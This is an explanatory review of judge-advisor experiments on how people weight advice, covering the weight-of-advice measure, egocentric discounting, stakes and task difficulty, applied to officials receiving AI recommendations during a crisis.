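# Taking Advice Under Time Pressure: Judge-Advisor Experiments and AI Advisers in a Crisis

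## How judge-advisor experiments measure the use of advice

A judge-advisor experiment is a laboratory study of how far people change their own judgment when they receive advice. One participant, called the judge, answers a question, sees an adviser's answer, and then gives a final answer, which the judge alone decides. Psychologists have run these experiments since the 1990s, mostly on harmless subjects such as the distance between two cities. The results bear on how much an AI system's recommendation would sway an official who has a few minutes to decide how to respond to a possible attack.

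The official is in a crisis, which combines a serious threat, surprise and little time to decide. Each of the three might change how a person treats advice, and not necessarily in the same direction. Someone short of time may be unable to check a recommendation, while someone facing a grave threat may be less willing to hand over the decision. To study these effects, researchers need a numerical measure of how much people use advice, and most experiments use the same one.

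### The procedure

Sniezek and Buckley (1995) introduced the judge-advisor system in *Cueing and Cognitive Conflict in Judge-Advisor Decision Making*. According to Treffenstädt (2017), in *The Consequences of Disregarding Advice in Judge-Advisor Systems*, it was meant to fill a gap between older research on group decisions, which dealt mainly with equal partners, and on individual decisions, which left other people out. Neither fits a minister with a staff, where several people contribute but only one decides. The judge-advisor system keeps this inequality but removes most of the conversation, so that researchers can isolate the effect of the advice.

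Schultze, Rakotoarisoa and Schulz-Hardt (2015), in *Effects of distance between initial estimates and advice on advice utilization*, followed the usual three steps. In the first of their six experiments, 27 students estimated the airline distance between pairs of European capitals. Each student first typed an estimate and rated their confidence in it from 1 to 7. The screen then showed an estimate from an adviser, described as someone who had come seventh out of 100 people on the same task. Finally, the student estimated the distance again, free to keep the first number, take the adviser's or choose any other, and gave a second confidence rating. Each student did this 60 times, and the five most accurate won cinema vouchers. In fact, a program produced the advice by raising or lowering the student's first estimate by between 5% and 75%, which let the researchers control how far the advice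 was from that estimate.

*A Systematic Review of Empirical Studies on Advice-Based Decisions* (Kämmer, Choshen-Hillel and colleagues, 2023) covers 143 studies from management and psychology. In the typical laboratory study, participants work alone, receive an anonymous peer's opinion whether they want it or not, and decide within minutes for a small payment. Apart from the short decision time, little in this setting resembles a crisis, where an official usually knows something of the adviser's record, has to answer to superiors and can often ask a follow-up question. The main advantage of the artificial setting is that researchers can vary only the advice and so know what caused a change in the answers. However, an effect found in students may be larger or smaller in a command post.

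### The weight of advice

From the three numbers in a trial, researchers compute the weight of advice. This is the share of the distance from the first estimate to the advice that the judge moves:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose an official first puts the chance of an attack at 40%, an AI system puts it at 80%, and the official settles on 52%. The official has moved 12 of the 40 points between the two first estimates, so the weight is 12/40, or 0.30. A weight of 0 means the judge ignored the advice, 0.50 means the judge split the difference, and 1 means the judge adopted the advice. The formula also works when the advice is lower than the judge's first estimate. An official who starts at 70%, hears 20% and ends at 55% has also given the advice a weight of 0.30.

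Rearranging the formula shows why psychologists speak of a weight:

final estimate = weight × advice + (1 − weight) × first estimate

In the first example this gives 0.30 × 80 + 0.70 × 40 = 52. The final answer is a weighted average in which the official's own estimate counts for more than twice as much as the machine's. Since the weight is a ratio, researchers can compare it across tasks that use kilometres, calories or percentages.

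The weight of advice alone does not show whether the judge used the advice well. Judges in estimation tasks move about a third of the way toward the advice on average, and psychologists usually read this as egocentric discounting, which means giving one's own estimate more weight, and advice less, than accuracy warrants. That reading requires a benchmark for the right weight, which Schultze and Chen (2025) provide in *The development of a task to study advice taking across nations*. Participants in their task play meteorologists who estimate a region's annual rainfall from several imperfect measurements, and a simulated colleague advises them using separate but equally precise measurements. The best final estimate weights each side in proportion to its number of measurements, so the right weight of advice is 0.50 if both have three and 0.67 if the judge has three and the colleague six. Outside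 the laboratory, nobody can count the measurements behind each estimate, so an official who gives an AI system's advice a weight of 0.30 may be giving it the right weight, or even too much.

### What the measure misses

When the advice equals the first estimate, the weight is undefined because the formula divides by zero. This happened in only 0.07% of cases in the first of Schultze and Chen's two studies, where answers could run from 1 to 5,000 millimetres. It should happen more often when people answer in round percentages. Advice close to the first estimate can produce extreme weights. An official who starts at 40%, hears 42% and ends at 45% has a weight of 2.5, and a few such scores can distort an average.

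Researchers therefore usually set scores above 1 to 1 and scores below 0 to 0. Fewer than 5% of scores fall outside the range, according to Schultze and colleagues, so this trimming rarely changes a result much. But it hides cases where judges move away from the advice. If the official at 40% sees the machine's 80% and drops to 30%, the weight of −0.25 is recorded as 0, the same score as for an official who ignored the advice. Anyone studying AI in government would want to tell the two apart, because the first official distrusts the system enough to move the other way. Trimming can also make noise look like an effect. If the advice is worthless and judges' scores scatter around zero, raising the negative ones to 0 pushes the average up. Schultze and Chen trimmed at −1 instead of 0 in their first study for this reason, because they wanted to test whether people can ignore useless advice.

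Even a true zero does not always mean that the advice had no effect. In the capital-cities experiment, students kept their first estimate about 80% of the time when the advice was closest to it, but Schultze and colleagues found that the students' confidence rose. An official who thinks the chance of attack is 40% and hears 42% may keep the same estimate but feel more ready to act on it. The weight of advice is then 0, although the advice may have changed what the official does next.

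Averaging the ratios also creates a statistical problem, because a small disagreement counts as heavily as a large one. If one judge starts 2 points from the advice and moves all 2, and another starts 40 points away and moves 8, their average weight is 0.60, but together they have covered only 10 of 42 points, or 24%. Rebholz, Biella and Hütter, in *Reassessing selected wisdom of crowds findings by process-consistent statistical modeling*, object more generally that these ratios mix what the judge produces with what the experimenter supplies. They propose estimating the weights by regression, which fits an equation relating final judgments to the advice and other information. The ratio is probably still used because it is easier to compute and explain.

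Regression can also estimate separate weights for several advisers, which a single ratio cannot. In *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI*, Liu and Sinchaisri (2026) had 69 participants forecast figures for a city's management, in some rounds with advice from both an organisation's AI and a personal AI assistant. In the fitted equation, the participant's own first judgment had roughly one-third of the weight, and the two recommendations had the rest.

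The formula fits worst when the judge must choose between distinct options. An official who must either evacuate an embassy or keep it open cannot move 30% of the way. In such tasks researchers usually count the share of decisions in which the final choice matches the advice. Treffenstädt points out that this measure is coarse unless each judge makes many decisions. It also includes agreement that existed before the advice, so an official who had already decided to evacuate counts as matching an AI that recommends evacuation. Researchers can avoid this problem by counting only how often judges who at first disagreed with the advice switch to it, but that count leaves out every case in which advice strengthened a choice.

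Vodrahalli, Daneshjou and colleagues (2021), in *Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?*, found a partial way to apply the usual formula to choices between two answers. They recruited more than 1,100 online workers for tasks such as deciding which of two cities a photograph showed. Participants answered on a slider running from certainty in one answer to certainty in the other, and set it again after seeing advice. The slider positions provide the numbers the formula needs, but the result still measures a shift in belief, and an official's belief can shift a good deal without changing the decision.

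The size of the effect also depends on the type of task. Kämmer and colleagues found weaker evidence of discounting in choices than in numerical estimates. A figure from distance estimates may therefore understate how readily people accept a recommendation to choose one action over another.

### What an average hides

Suppose ten officials each start with an estimate of 40%, an AI system advises 80%, and their mean weight of advice is 0.40. All ten may have moved 40% of the way to the advice and ended at 56%, or six may have stayed at 40% while four adopted the system's answer of 80%. The average final estimate is 56% in both cases. But if each official would order a military alert only above 70%, four would order one in the second case and none would in the first.

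Weights of advice tend to cluster at 0 (ignoring the advice), 0.50 (averaging it with one's own estimate) and 1 (adopting it fully). Schultze and Chen gave the rainfall task to 149 German and 142 Chinese students and found mean weights of 0.37 and 0.44, respectively. The Chinese students' mean was higher because they ignored the advice less often and averaged more often, not simply because they moved a little further on every trial. The most common response was to ignore the advice among the German students and to average among the Chinese students.

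Himmelstein and Budescu (2022), in *Decline, Adopt, or Compromise*, describe a model that separates these responses. In the first stage the judge declines the advice (weight 0), adopts it (weight 1) or compromises. Only a judge who compromises reaches the second stage, which settles how far to move, somewhere strictly between 0 and 1. The model is called "dual hurdle" because it treats the two extreme responses separately from the range between them. It estimates the chance of each first-stage response and, for the compromisers, an average weight and how widely individual weights spread around it. A researcher can then ask whether some condition, such as a deadline, acts on the first stage, the second or both. The mean weight follows from the parts:

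mean weight = chance of adopting + (chance of compromising × average weight when compromising)

The invented figures below show why the parts matter. The second and third rows have the same mean, but only the second row has more people adopting the adviser's answer unchanged.

| Case | Decline | Compromise | Average weight when compromising | Adopt | Mean weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 40% | 50% | 0.50 | 10% | 0.35 |
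| More people adopt | 25% | 50% | 0.50 | 25% | 0.50 |
| Compromisers move further | 40% | 50% | 0.80 | 10% | 0.50 |

Himmelstein and Budescu applied this split to older experiments. In data that Logg and colleagues published in 2019, people gave more weight to advice from an algorithm than to advice from humans. The difference arose in the first stage, where both laypeople and experts were more likely to adopt the algorithm's answer. Vodrahalli and colleagues reached a compatible result with their own two-stage model. Whether participants changed their answer at all depended on whether the advice was labelled as coming from an AI or a human, and on which of the two they thought was better at the task. Those who did change their answer moved it in much the same way under either label. So the label seems to matter mostly when a person decides whether to use the advice.

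Himmelstein and Budescu call the first stage a low-effort decision and the second a high-effort judgment. If that is right, a person in a hurry might skip the second stage and either accept the advice in full or ignore it. But Himmelstein and Budescu infer the stages from the pattern of answers, and their model includes no measure of effort, so this remains a hypothesis.

In the largest application of the model so far, *When and Why Advice-Taking Strategies Differ*, Helmer, Ventura and colleagues analyzed more than 100,000 observations from 49 studies. They found that compromise was the most common response overall and full adoption was fairly rare. Responses varied a great deal across studies and individuals, and in some studies people declined advice more often than they compromised.

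### Overreliance and dependence

A high weight of advice can be a sensible response to a good adviser. The usual worry about AI advice is overreliance, or following advice when it is wrong, which researchers usually measure as the share of wrong recommendations that people accept. Unlike the weight of advice, this measure requires researchers to know which recommendations were wrong. If a system gets nine of ten recommendations right and an official accepts all ten, the official's overreliance is 100 percent, but the official may still have done better than by working alone.

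Dependence, by contrast, means adopting an adviser's answer without having a judgment of one's own to check it against. Two officials may both give the AI system's estimate of 80% as their final answer. One had first made her own estimate of 40%, then compared the evidence and changed her mind, while the other started without an estimate. If the system is wrong, only the first official had much chance of noticing.

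The standard procedure is poorly suited to detecting dependence on advice because it makes every judge commit to an estimate before the advice arrives. Some of Schultze and Chen's trials come close to showing dependence. When judges had no rainfall measurements and could only guess, while the adviser had at least one measurement, they gave the advice a weight of 0.89. This was reasonable, since the best weight was 1, but the judges had no information with which to catch an error in the advice.

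If the advice appears together with the problem, there is no first estimate to subtract, so the formula can't be used. Kämmer and colleagues cite experiments in which people who had not made their own estimate ended up closer to the adviser's than people who had. An official in a crisis could easily be in that position if the system's answer is on the screen before they have had time to form their own.

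## Why people give advice too little weight

Judges in these experiments usually move less than halfway towards advice, even when the adviser is as accurate as they are. Psychologists disagree about why, and about whether it is a mistake. The cause matters for predicting what officials will do in a crisis. If people discount advice because they have their own reasons in mind, they should discount it less when they have no time to think of any, but they might discount it just as much if the cause is distrust of the adviser.

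### How large the discount is

The largest estimate comes from Bailey, Leon and colleagues (2022), in *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making*. They combined 346 results from 129 separate datasets, covering 17,296 people, and found an average weight of 0.39.

That average of 0.39 is precise, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.37 to 0.42, but individual results vary widely, and the two highest were above 0.90. Nearly all of the variation comes from differences between experiments, or between conditions within one experiment, and less than 1% comes from chance differences between samples of people. The average therefore describes the experiments that psychologists happen to have run, and a new setting could easily produce a different figure.

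Bailey and colleagues looked for characteristics that might explain the variation. The participants' average age, the share of women and how individualist the country was made no detectable difference, although very few studies involved children or people over 65. The experimenters' description of the adviser mattered most. People moved 32% of the way towards the advice when the description suggested it was poor, 37% when the description was neutral and 48% when it suggested the advice was good, for instance because the adviser was an expert.

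The small gap between 32% and 37% suggests that people treat an adviser they know nothing about almost as warily as one they expect to be poor. In *Advice Taking in Decision Making*, Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000) found that when judges dealt with advisers repeatedly, the advisers lost a good reputation more easily than they gained one. Officials may therefore place little trust in an AI system that is new to them, and lose that trust after a few errors.

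Bailey and colleagues report that the perceived quality of advice predicts its weight even after accounting for other factors, but that its actual accuracy does not. The claim about accuracy is weaker than it sounds, because they could code accuracy for only 35% of the results and so left it out of the joint analysis. When they examined accuracy alone, it did predict weight. Their data do show that the weight people gave advice differed substantially with how it was described, which is a risk if someone describes a system as better than it is.

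The true average may be lower than 0.39. Small studies seem to have been published more often when they found high weights, and a standard test for this bias was positive (p = 0.012). When Bailey and colleagues adjusted for the studies that appeared to be missing, the three figures fell to 29%, 36% and 41%, with the largest drop for advisers presented as good. These corrections are uncertain because the same test found no clear bias within any of the three groups.

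### What the right weight would be

A weight of 0.39 is too low only if the right weight is higher. Suppose that the judge and the adviser both make errors, that neither tends to be too high or too low, and that their errors are independent. Let J be the typical size of the judge's errors and A the typical size of the adviser's (strictly, their standard deviations). If the judge gives the advice a weight of w, the variance of the error in the final estimate is:

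error variance = (1 − w)² × J² + w² × A²

This is smallest when:

w = J² / (J² + A²)

The best weight on advice is the judge's error variance divided by the sum of the judge's and the adviser's error variances. If the two are equally accurate, this weight is 0.50. Averaging helps because their errors sometimes fall on opposite sides of the truth and partly cancel out.

Suppose an official estimates the number of vehicles in a military column with a typical error of 20, and an AI system estimates it with a typical error of 10. The variances are 400 and 100, so the best weight on the system's advice is 400/500, or 0.80. The table shows the typical error of the official's final estimate at several weights, both in this case and when the system is no better than the official.

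| Weight of advice | Both have a typical error of 20 | Official 20, system 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20.0 | 20.0 |
| 0.39 | 14.5 | 12.8 |
| 0.50 | 14.1 | 11.2 |
| 0.80 | 16.5 | 8.9 |
| 1 | 20.0 | 10.0 |

When the official and the adviser are equally accurate, the usual discount barely raises the error, from 14.1 at the best possible weight to 14.5 at a weight of 0.39. The discount raises the error much more when the adviser is the better system, and the official would then do better to adopt the system's answer outright than to give it the usual weight.

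In experiments with equally good advisers, too, giving advice too little weight adds little error. In *Receiving Other People's Advice*, Yaniv (2004) asked 30 students for the dates of 15 historical events, then showed them estimates drawn at random from those of other students. They gave the advice a weight of 0.27. By the formula, this would have been right if the advisers' typical error had been about 64% larger than their own, but the advisers were slightly more accurate, missing by an average of 50 years against the students' 56. Even so, using the advice cut the students' average error by a fifth. Yaniv then used the true dates to work out the best weight for each answer, which averaged 0.44. Raising every weight by 0.17, the average shortfall, would have reduced the final errors by only another 3–6%, a gain too small to distinguish from chance.

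The formula also requires independent errors. If an official and an AI system both rely on the same faulty report, their errors will tend to go in the same direction. Between equals, the best weight is still 0.50, but averaging reduces error less. In the unequal case above, a correlation of 0.5 between the errors raises the best weight from 0.80 to 1, because the official's estimate then adds no useful information to the system's estimate.

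### Competing explanations

Yaniv and Kleinberger argue that judges give advice too little weight because they know the reasons for their own answer but see only the adviser's number. In Yaniv's results, students who knew more history gave the advice a weight of 0.20, compared with 0.33 for those who knew less. This fits the explanation, since the students who knew more presumably had more reasons to recall. But they also had better grounds for trusting their own answers, so the result is weak evidence for the explanation.

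*Vigilant conservatism in evaluating communicated information* (Trouche, Johansson and colleagues, 2018) reports a more direct test. Online participants estimated life expectancy in eight countries, then saw each of their answers next to someone else's and could revise it. On one question in the first experiment, the program secretly showed an arbitrary number as the participant's own answer and the participant's real answer as the advice. About three-quarters of participants said afterwards that they had not noticed.

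These participants gave the "advice", which was really their own earlier judgment, a weight of only 0.39. If people favour the answer whose reasons they know, they should have moved most of the way to it. They still gave it more weight than the 0.23 they gave to real advice, perhaps because they remembered some of their reasons or because the number felt familiar. In two further experiments, the false "own" answer was one that the participant had given for a different country, so the two numbers were equally familiar. Participants then gave their real answers weights of 0.26 and 0.29. People seem to favour an answer partly because they believe it is theirs, whether or not they produced it.

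Participants might still be inventing reasons for whatever answer they believe is their own. Trouche and colleagues tried to rule this out by asking a fourth group to answer as quickly as possible, and this group discounted the advice just as heavily. However, its members took 5.4 seconds per question, compared with 6.3 seconds without the instruction, so they may have had time to think of a reason.

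Soll and Mannes (2011), in *Judgmental aggregation strategies depend on whether the self is involved*, also found that people treat their own estimates differently from other people's. Participants often ignored advice when revising their own estimates but averaged two estimates from other people, despite receiving the same feedback about past accuracy.

Another explanation is anchoring, the tendency to start from a number and adjust too little. Trouche and colleagues object that anchors usually wear off quickly, but judges still discount advice when they work on other questions after making their first estimate. Many experiments weaken this objection because they show judges their first estimate again beside the advice, which could renew the anchor. Wang and Du (2018), in *Why Does Advice Discounting Occur?*, raise a better objection. Anchoring implies that people move part of the way toward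 the advice, but many do not move at all and some adopt it completely.

People may also think they are better than their advisers. Soll and Mannes found that judges did overrate themselves in this way, but Trouche and colleagues report that these judges still discounted advice after the analysis accounted for this. Overrating oneself is therefore probably only part of the explanation.

Wang and Du propose that people discount advice because they are confident in their own answers and have little trust in the advice. In their first study, 50 people in China estimated the number of coins in photographs of a glass and gave the advice a weight of 0.24. On scales from 0 to 6, they rated their confidence at 3.43 and their trust at 2.22. Together, the two ratings accounted for about half of the variation in weight between participants. But participants rated their trust after giving their final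 answers, by judging, for example, whether the advice was close to the true values. Someone who has just followed advice has a reason to call it accurate, so the trust ratings may partly result from how people used the advice.

Their other studies avoid some of this difficulty by changing confidence or trust directly. Blurring the photographs lowered people's confidence and raised the weight they gave to advice. In the third study, people gave a weight of 0.51 to an adviser described as trained and capable, and 0.20 to one described as untrained and average. But Wang and Du also gave the "expert" more accurate estimates, so the 0.31 gap combines the effects of the description and the better advice.

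Several of these explanations could be true at once. The best-supported ones are that people favour an answer because they regard it as theirs, and that they use advice more when they have reason to trust the adviser. A good track record could make officials trust an AI system more, but it would not by itself remove their preference for an answer they had already given.

### How distance changes the weight

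The weight also depends on how far the advice is from the judge's first estimate. Yaniv tested this by giving students advice that was near, intermediate or far. In one experiment, where the average distances were about 24, 50 and 94 years, the weight fell from 0.33 to 0.27 and then 0.17 among the more knowledgeable students, but showed no steady decline among the less knowledgeable (0.44, 0.53 and 0.49). Yaniv's explanation is that a very different opinion forces people to consider that either they or the adviser must be badly wrong, and those who know the subject conclude that it is the adviser.

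Schultze and colleagues challenged the idea of a steady decline. They argued that three broad categories could not show what happens when advice is very close. Their six experiments varied the distance in small steps, from about 5% of the first estimate to as much as 150% in some cases. The weight judges gave the advice rose steeply at first, peaked when the advice was about 64% away from their first estimate, and then fell slightly. For a judge who first guessed 1,000 kilometres, the peak would be at advice of about 360 or 1,640 kilometres. The rise was clear in all six experiments, but the fall was statistically significant in only three. The weight followed the same curve in the experiment that used historical dates and a payment scheme like Yaniv's.

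People gave low weight to advice very close to their first answer mainly because they kept that answer, as they usually did in the capital-cities experiment. This lowers the average weight that researchers measure, but some of this discounting is harmless, because moving to such close advice would usually have changed accuracy very little.

People can give distant advice less weight than near advice and still move further towards it. Schultze and colleagues found that people moved further as the advice became more distant, even where its weight had begun to fall. Yaniv's averages likewise imply that the knowledgeable students moved by roughly 8 years for near advice and 16 for far advice. Suppose an official who expects 100 vehicles gives a weight of 0.35 to advice of 150 and 0.30 to advice of 250. The final estimates are about 118 and 145. If the true number is 100, the more distant advice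 causes the larger error despite its lower weight.

### Whether discounting protects people

Trouche and colleagues argue that discounting advice is a sensible default. Other people's interests rarely match one's own exactly, so anyone who gave every opinion equal weight would be easy to mislead. On this view, people prefer their own judgment until they have evidence that the adviser is honest and competent, or hear a good argument. The habit would then serve them well in everyday life, even if it loses them a little money in experiments where nobody is trying to deceive them about the answer.

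Jaquiery makes a similar case in *Behavioural responses to advice contexts* and tested whether people adjust their caution to the adviser's motives. Participants estimated the dates of events with help from two advisers. They read that one would always give the best advice possible and that the other might sometimes try to mislead them, but the program generated both advisers' answers in the same way. Even when participants judged a piece of advice to be honest, they gave it a weight of 0.67 if it came from the first adviser and 0.48 if it came from the second. Only 15 people contributed to this comparison, although an earlier study with the same design had the same result.

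So people respond to an adviser's apparent motives, and some of their caution is about the adviser rather than the answer. This does not show that discounting evolved to protect against deception, a conclusion Trouche and colleagues reach largely by ruling out other explanations. Jaquiery's participants seem to have given too little weight even to the adviser they trusted. Their first answers were off by an average of 19 years and the advice by 8, so the formula would justify giving the advice a weight of about 0.85.

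Caution is a better reason for the general habit of discounting advice than for discounting it in any particular case. Yaniv's students had no reason to suspect other students of misleading them, so their discounting was a mistake, though it did little harm. An official might have a good reason for caution if an adversary could have tampered with an AI system's data. But if the system is sound and much more accurate than the official, the same caution could do serious harm.

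### When the stakes are high

Most of this evidence comes from people who had a few dollars at stake. Early evidence suggested that people use advice differently when a judgment matters more. In *Taking advice*, Harvey and Fischer (1997) gave people different amounts of training on a task in which some judgments mattered more than others. The experienced participants took about twice as much advice on the most important judgments. Harvey and Fischer suggested that people wanted to share responsibility when an error would have serious consequences.

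*Advice taking when the stakes are high* (Løhre and Halkjelsvik, 2024) studies decisions with much larger stakes, on the Norwegian television show *Alle mot 1* ("All against 1"). A contestant answers questions such as how many metres a cow walks in 24 hours, and wins a round by coming closer to the truth than the average answer of the viewers, who play through an app. Everyone has 30 seconds to give an estimate. Three times in the show, the contestant can get advice before settling on a final answer, once from friends or family, once from celebrities in the studio and once from the average answer in their home town. The prize can reach 100,000 kroner (about $10,000), and the average sum at stake in the final round was about a month's pay.

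Over five seasons, 49 contestants received advice on 147 judgments and gave it an average weight of 0.58 (95% confidence interval 0.52 to 0.64), which is more than they gave their own estimates. They adopted the advice completely 22% of the time, compared with 2–13% in the laboratory studies that Løhre and Halkjelsvik cite. They ignored it 12% of the time, compared with 25–60% in those studies.

It is less clear that the money was the reason. Contestants saved their advice for questions worth more money. In the last four seasons, nobody used it in the first round, and about 85% used it in each of the last two. But in the final round, where the sum at stake ranged from 3,000 to 90,000 kroner, the correlation between the sum and the weight they gave advice was 0.001. That analysis covered only 39 finals, so a moderate relation in either direction remains possible.

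The show differs from a laboratory in several other ways. Hundreds of thousands of people were watching, which may have made it embarrassing to ignore a friend's suggestion. The advisers in the studio could explain their answers, and the questions were unusually hard, which tends to raise the weight of advice. Contestants also chose when to ask, but this probably explains little. The weight was no higher in the early rounds (0.54), when they could save their advice for later, than in the last round (0.59), when many had to use it or forgo it.

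Even a weight of 0.58 might be too low, because the advice usually came from more than one person. If everyone is equally accurate and their errors are independent, the average of three advisers should get a weight of 0.75, and the average of hundreds of people should get nearly 1. Contestants gave their home town's average a weight of 0.61. But these averages were only about as accurate as the contestants' own estimates, so the errors were evidently not independent.

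Løhre and Halkjelsvik also cite a study by Pálfi and colleagues (2022) that is closer to the case of officials with AI advisers. Family doctors read descriptions of patients, estimated the chance of cancer and then saw an algorithm's estimate. On average, they gave the algorithm's estimate a weight of 0.54. The patients were hypothetical, so nothing real was at stake, but the doctors were professionals making a familiar kind of judgment. Together with the game show, this suggests that people outside the usual student experiments don't always discount advice heavily.

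Relying more on advice did not make the contestants noticeably more accurate. They won 58 of the rounds in which they took advice, and would have won 59 if they had ignored it every time. The main reason is that the contestant and the adviser were both too high or both too low in 117 of the 147 cases, so combining their answers could do little to cancel the errors. An official and an AI system would have the same problem if they relied on the same mistaken intelligence report, whatever weight the official gave to the advice.

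## Why hard and uncertain tasks raise the use of advice

An official who usually discounts an AI system's advice might stop doing so when the problem is hard. Several experiments suggest that people use advice more on hard tasks. The evidence that they use it too much comes mainly from one paper, whose data are now in doubt.

### Gino and Moore's two studies

Francesca Gino and Don Moore reported this effect in *Effects of Task Difficulty on Use of Advice* (2006), a working paper published in the *Journal of Behavioral Decision Making* in 2007. Participants guessed people's weight from photographs and could revise each guess after seeing another participant's. They relied too much on this advice when the task was hard and too little when it was easy. The pattern was the same whether they received advice automatically or had to ask for it.

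Both studies were small, with 25 people in the first and 40 in the second according to Bailey and colleagues, and nearly all were students in the United States. The average weights of advice, with easy and hard tasks combined, were 0.59 and 0.52. Both are well above the overall average of 0.39 that Bailey and colleagues found, but other experiments in which people guessed weights have produced averages from 0.32 to 0.69.

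Using more advice on a hard task may sound sensible, but it is a mistake if the task is equally hard for the adviser, because the best weight depends on how accurate the two are relative to each other. Suppose that blurring a photograph raises both people's typical error from 5 to 15 kilograms. The adviser's guess has become less reliable, but so has the judge's, and the best weight is still 0.50. In general, if difficulty multiplies the judge's typical error J and the adviser's typical error A by the same number k, then k cancels out:

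w = (kJ)² / ((kJ)² + (kA)²) = J² / (J² + A²)

Difficulty changes the best weight to give advice only when it affects the judge and the adviser unequally. The table uses the earlier example of the official and the AI system counting vehicles in a military column. Its figures are invented, and it assumes that the two make independent errors.

| What makes the count harder | Official's typical error | System's typical error | Best weight of advice |
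|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20 | 10 | 0.80 |
| Fog that doubles both errors | 40 | 20 | 0.80 |
| A poor screen that doubles only the official's error | 40 | 10 | 0.94 |
| Camouflage that quadruples only the system's error | 20 | 40 | 0.20 |

The official may feel equally unsure in the fog and with the poor screen, but only the poor screen is a reason to rely more on the system. If camouflage fools the system, the official may not notice any difficulty.

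People probably make this mistake because they notice their own difficulties more than other people's. Moore and Small (2007) argue in *Error and Bias in Comparative Judgment* that people think they are better than others at easy tasks and worse at hard ones because they know more about themselves than about others. Someone who knows they are doing badly, but knows little about how others are doing, can reasonably guess that the others are doing less badly. A judge who reasons this way about a blurred photograph would overrate the adviser.

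Moore wrote both papers, but other researchers have found the same pattern. Korbmacher, Kwan and Feldman (2022), in *Both better and worse than others depending on difficulty*, repeated a 1999 experiment with 756 American online workers and again found that people rated themselves above average for easy abilities and below average for difficult ones. This makes Gino and Moore's result more plausible, although participants in the repeated experiment received no advice.

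### Who handled the data

Journals have retracted several of Gino's other papers because of problems with their data. On the website Many Co-Authors, her co-authors state who collected and kept the data for the papers they wrote with her. In his entry for this paper, last updated in November 2024, Moore says he believes Gino collected, entered and analysed the data for both studies. He never had access to the raw data and does not have the data needed to reproduce the published results.

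Moore also links to a replication that failed to confirm the results, but he doesn't give its size or methods in his statement. He writes that he is "unsure what to think about the truth or replicability of the paper's claims," though he makes no accusation about this paper.

The retraction of other papers does not show that these results are false, but the only co-author cannot vouch for them. The two samples, of 25 and 40 people, would be weak evidence even if the data were beyond doubt. Later papers often cite the result as established, but those citations add no evidence. The remaining evidence has to come from experiments that other people ran.

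### Independent tests of difficulty

One such test is Wang and Du's coin study, where blurring the photographs raised the weight of advice.

*Humans rely more on algorithms than social influence* (Bogert, Schecter and Watson, 2021) reports a much larger test. In three experiments, about 1,500 online workers estimated the number of people in photographs of crowds of 15 to 5,000. Each participant saw five easy and five hard pictures. The easy ones were enlarged corners of the hard ones, so the two sets looked alike apart from the number of people. After making a first estimate, participants saw advice labelled as either the estimate of an algorithm trained on 5,000 images or the average guess of 5,000 people. Bogert and colleagues registered their hypotheses in advance, which made it harder to choose an analysis that suited the results.

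In the first experiment, participants gave advice about 0.15 more weight on hard pictures than on easy ones. The difference fell to 0.08 after controlling for confidence and other factors, but lower confidence is probably part of why difficulty makes people use advice more. In all three experiments, moving from easy to hard pictures raised the weight of advice labelled as an algorithm's by just under 0.04 more than the weight of advice labelled as a crowd's.

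These results show that people use advice more on hard tasks, but not that they use it too much. In the first two experiments the advice was always the correct answer, so participants who gave it more weight were more accurate. They did not know the advice was correct, but they could reasonably expect a trained algorithm, or the average of 5,000 guesses, to estimate the size of a crowd of thousands better than they could.

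The third experiment is more worrying because it suggests that people are worse at telling good advice from bad when the task is hard. Half of the advice was correct and the other half was twice the true number. On easy pictures, participants gave the correct advice about 0.11 more weight than the wrong advice. The fitted effect of difficulty on this gap was −0.146, which would remove it on hard pictures. People who cannot judge the size of a crowd are also unlikely to notice when advice is twice the true number.

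Part of the effect in these experiments may come from how far the advice was from people's first estimates. Those estimates were less accurate on hard pictures, so correct advice was usually further away, and advice at a moderate distance tends to get more weight than advice that is very close. Hütter and Ache (2016), in *Seeking advice*, had 35 students estimate the calories in 20 dishes, with advice that was on average either 31 or 242 calories away from the first estimate. The weight was 0.05 for the close advice and 0.17 for the distant advice, although the dishes were equally hard in both conditions. The result reversed when Hütter and Ache included extreme scores. Even so, an experiment on difficulty should control for distance.

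Other studies did not find that people rely more on algorithms when tasks are harder. Bogert and colleagues cite 2019 experiments by Logg and colleagues, in which difficulty did not change people's preference for algorithms. They also cite a 2020 study of forecasters by Abeliuk and colleagues, in which people relied less on algorithms as tasks became harder. Bogert and colleagues varied difficulty more precisely, but their task was counting, while an official in a crisis often has to forecast.

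### Lack of knowledge

A task can be hard for everyone or only for a judge who knows little about the subject. The two feel similar to the judge, but only the second is a reason to give a better-informed adviser more weight.

Harvey and Fischer found that judges took more advice from advisers more experienced than themselves, and that they took more as the gap in experience grew. Judges in the rainfall task also relied heavily on advice when they had no measurements of their own. Schultze and Chen designed that task partly because earlier comparisons between countries had not separated the effects of culture from those of task difficulty. If a question about European capitals is harder for Chinese students than for German ones, the Chinese students may use more advice for that reason alone.

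In the extreme case, the judge has no opinion of their own. Yaniv et al. (2012) distinguish people who revise their own view from people who know so little that they can only combine what others tell them. A minister appointed last week may have no view of a border dispute to weigh against a system's forecast, whereas one who has followed the dispute for years can weigh the forecast against her own.

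### Questions without a known answer

Bailey and colleagues' meta-analysis also covers a different kind of uncertainty, found in questions that do not necessarily have a single correct answer. It compared these subjective or uncertain questions, such as stock forecasts and ratings of a service, with objective ones, such as the number of coins in a jar. When the adviser was described neutrally, people moved 55% of the way to the advice on subjective or uncertain questions and 35% on objective ones. The difference remained after accounting for payment and for rewards for accuracy, but it did not appear when people had reason to think the adviser was good or poor.

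This result does not confirm Gino and Moore's, because Bailey and colleagues did not code task difficulty. They classed guessing someone's weight as objective, no matter how blurred the photograph was. The gap also does not seem to depend on Gino's data. Papers with Gino as first author supplied 16 of the 129 datasets, and in those the average weight given to advice was about 0.45 for objective questions and 0.43 for uncertain ones. Removing them would probably widen the gap.

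A more serious problem is that the uncertain questions have little in common. They include rating doctors, choosing a car and, in two studies of children under six, deciding how much to feed animals. The children gave advice a weight of 0.69 in one study and 0.75 in the other. Average weights varied widely even among forecasts, from 0.51 to 0.68 in three experiments on coffee sales and from 0.27 to 0.42 in five on stock prices. In the city-management forecasts that Liu and Sinchaisri studied, people gave a weight of 0.41 to advice from a personal AI assistant and 0.44 to advice from a human expert. The 55% figure is therefore a poor guide to how much officials would use advice about a military threat.

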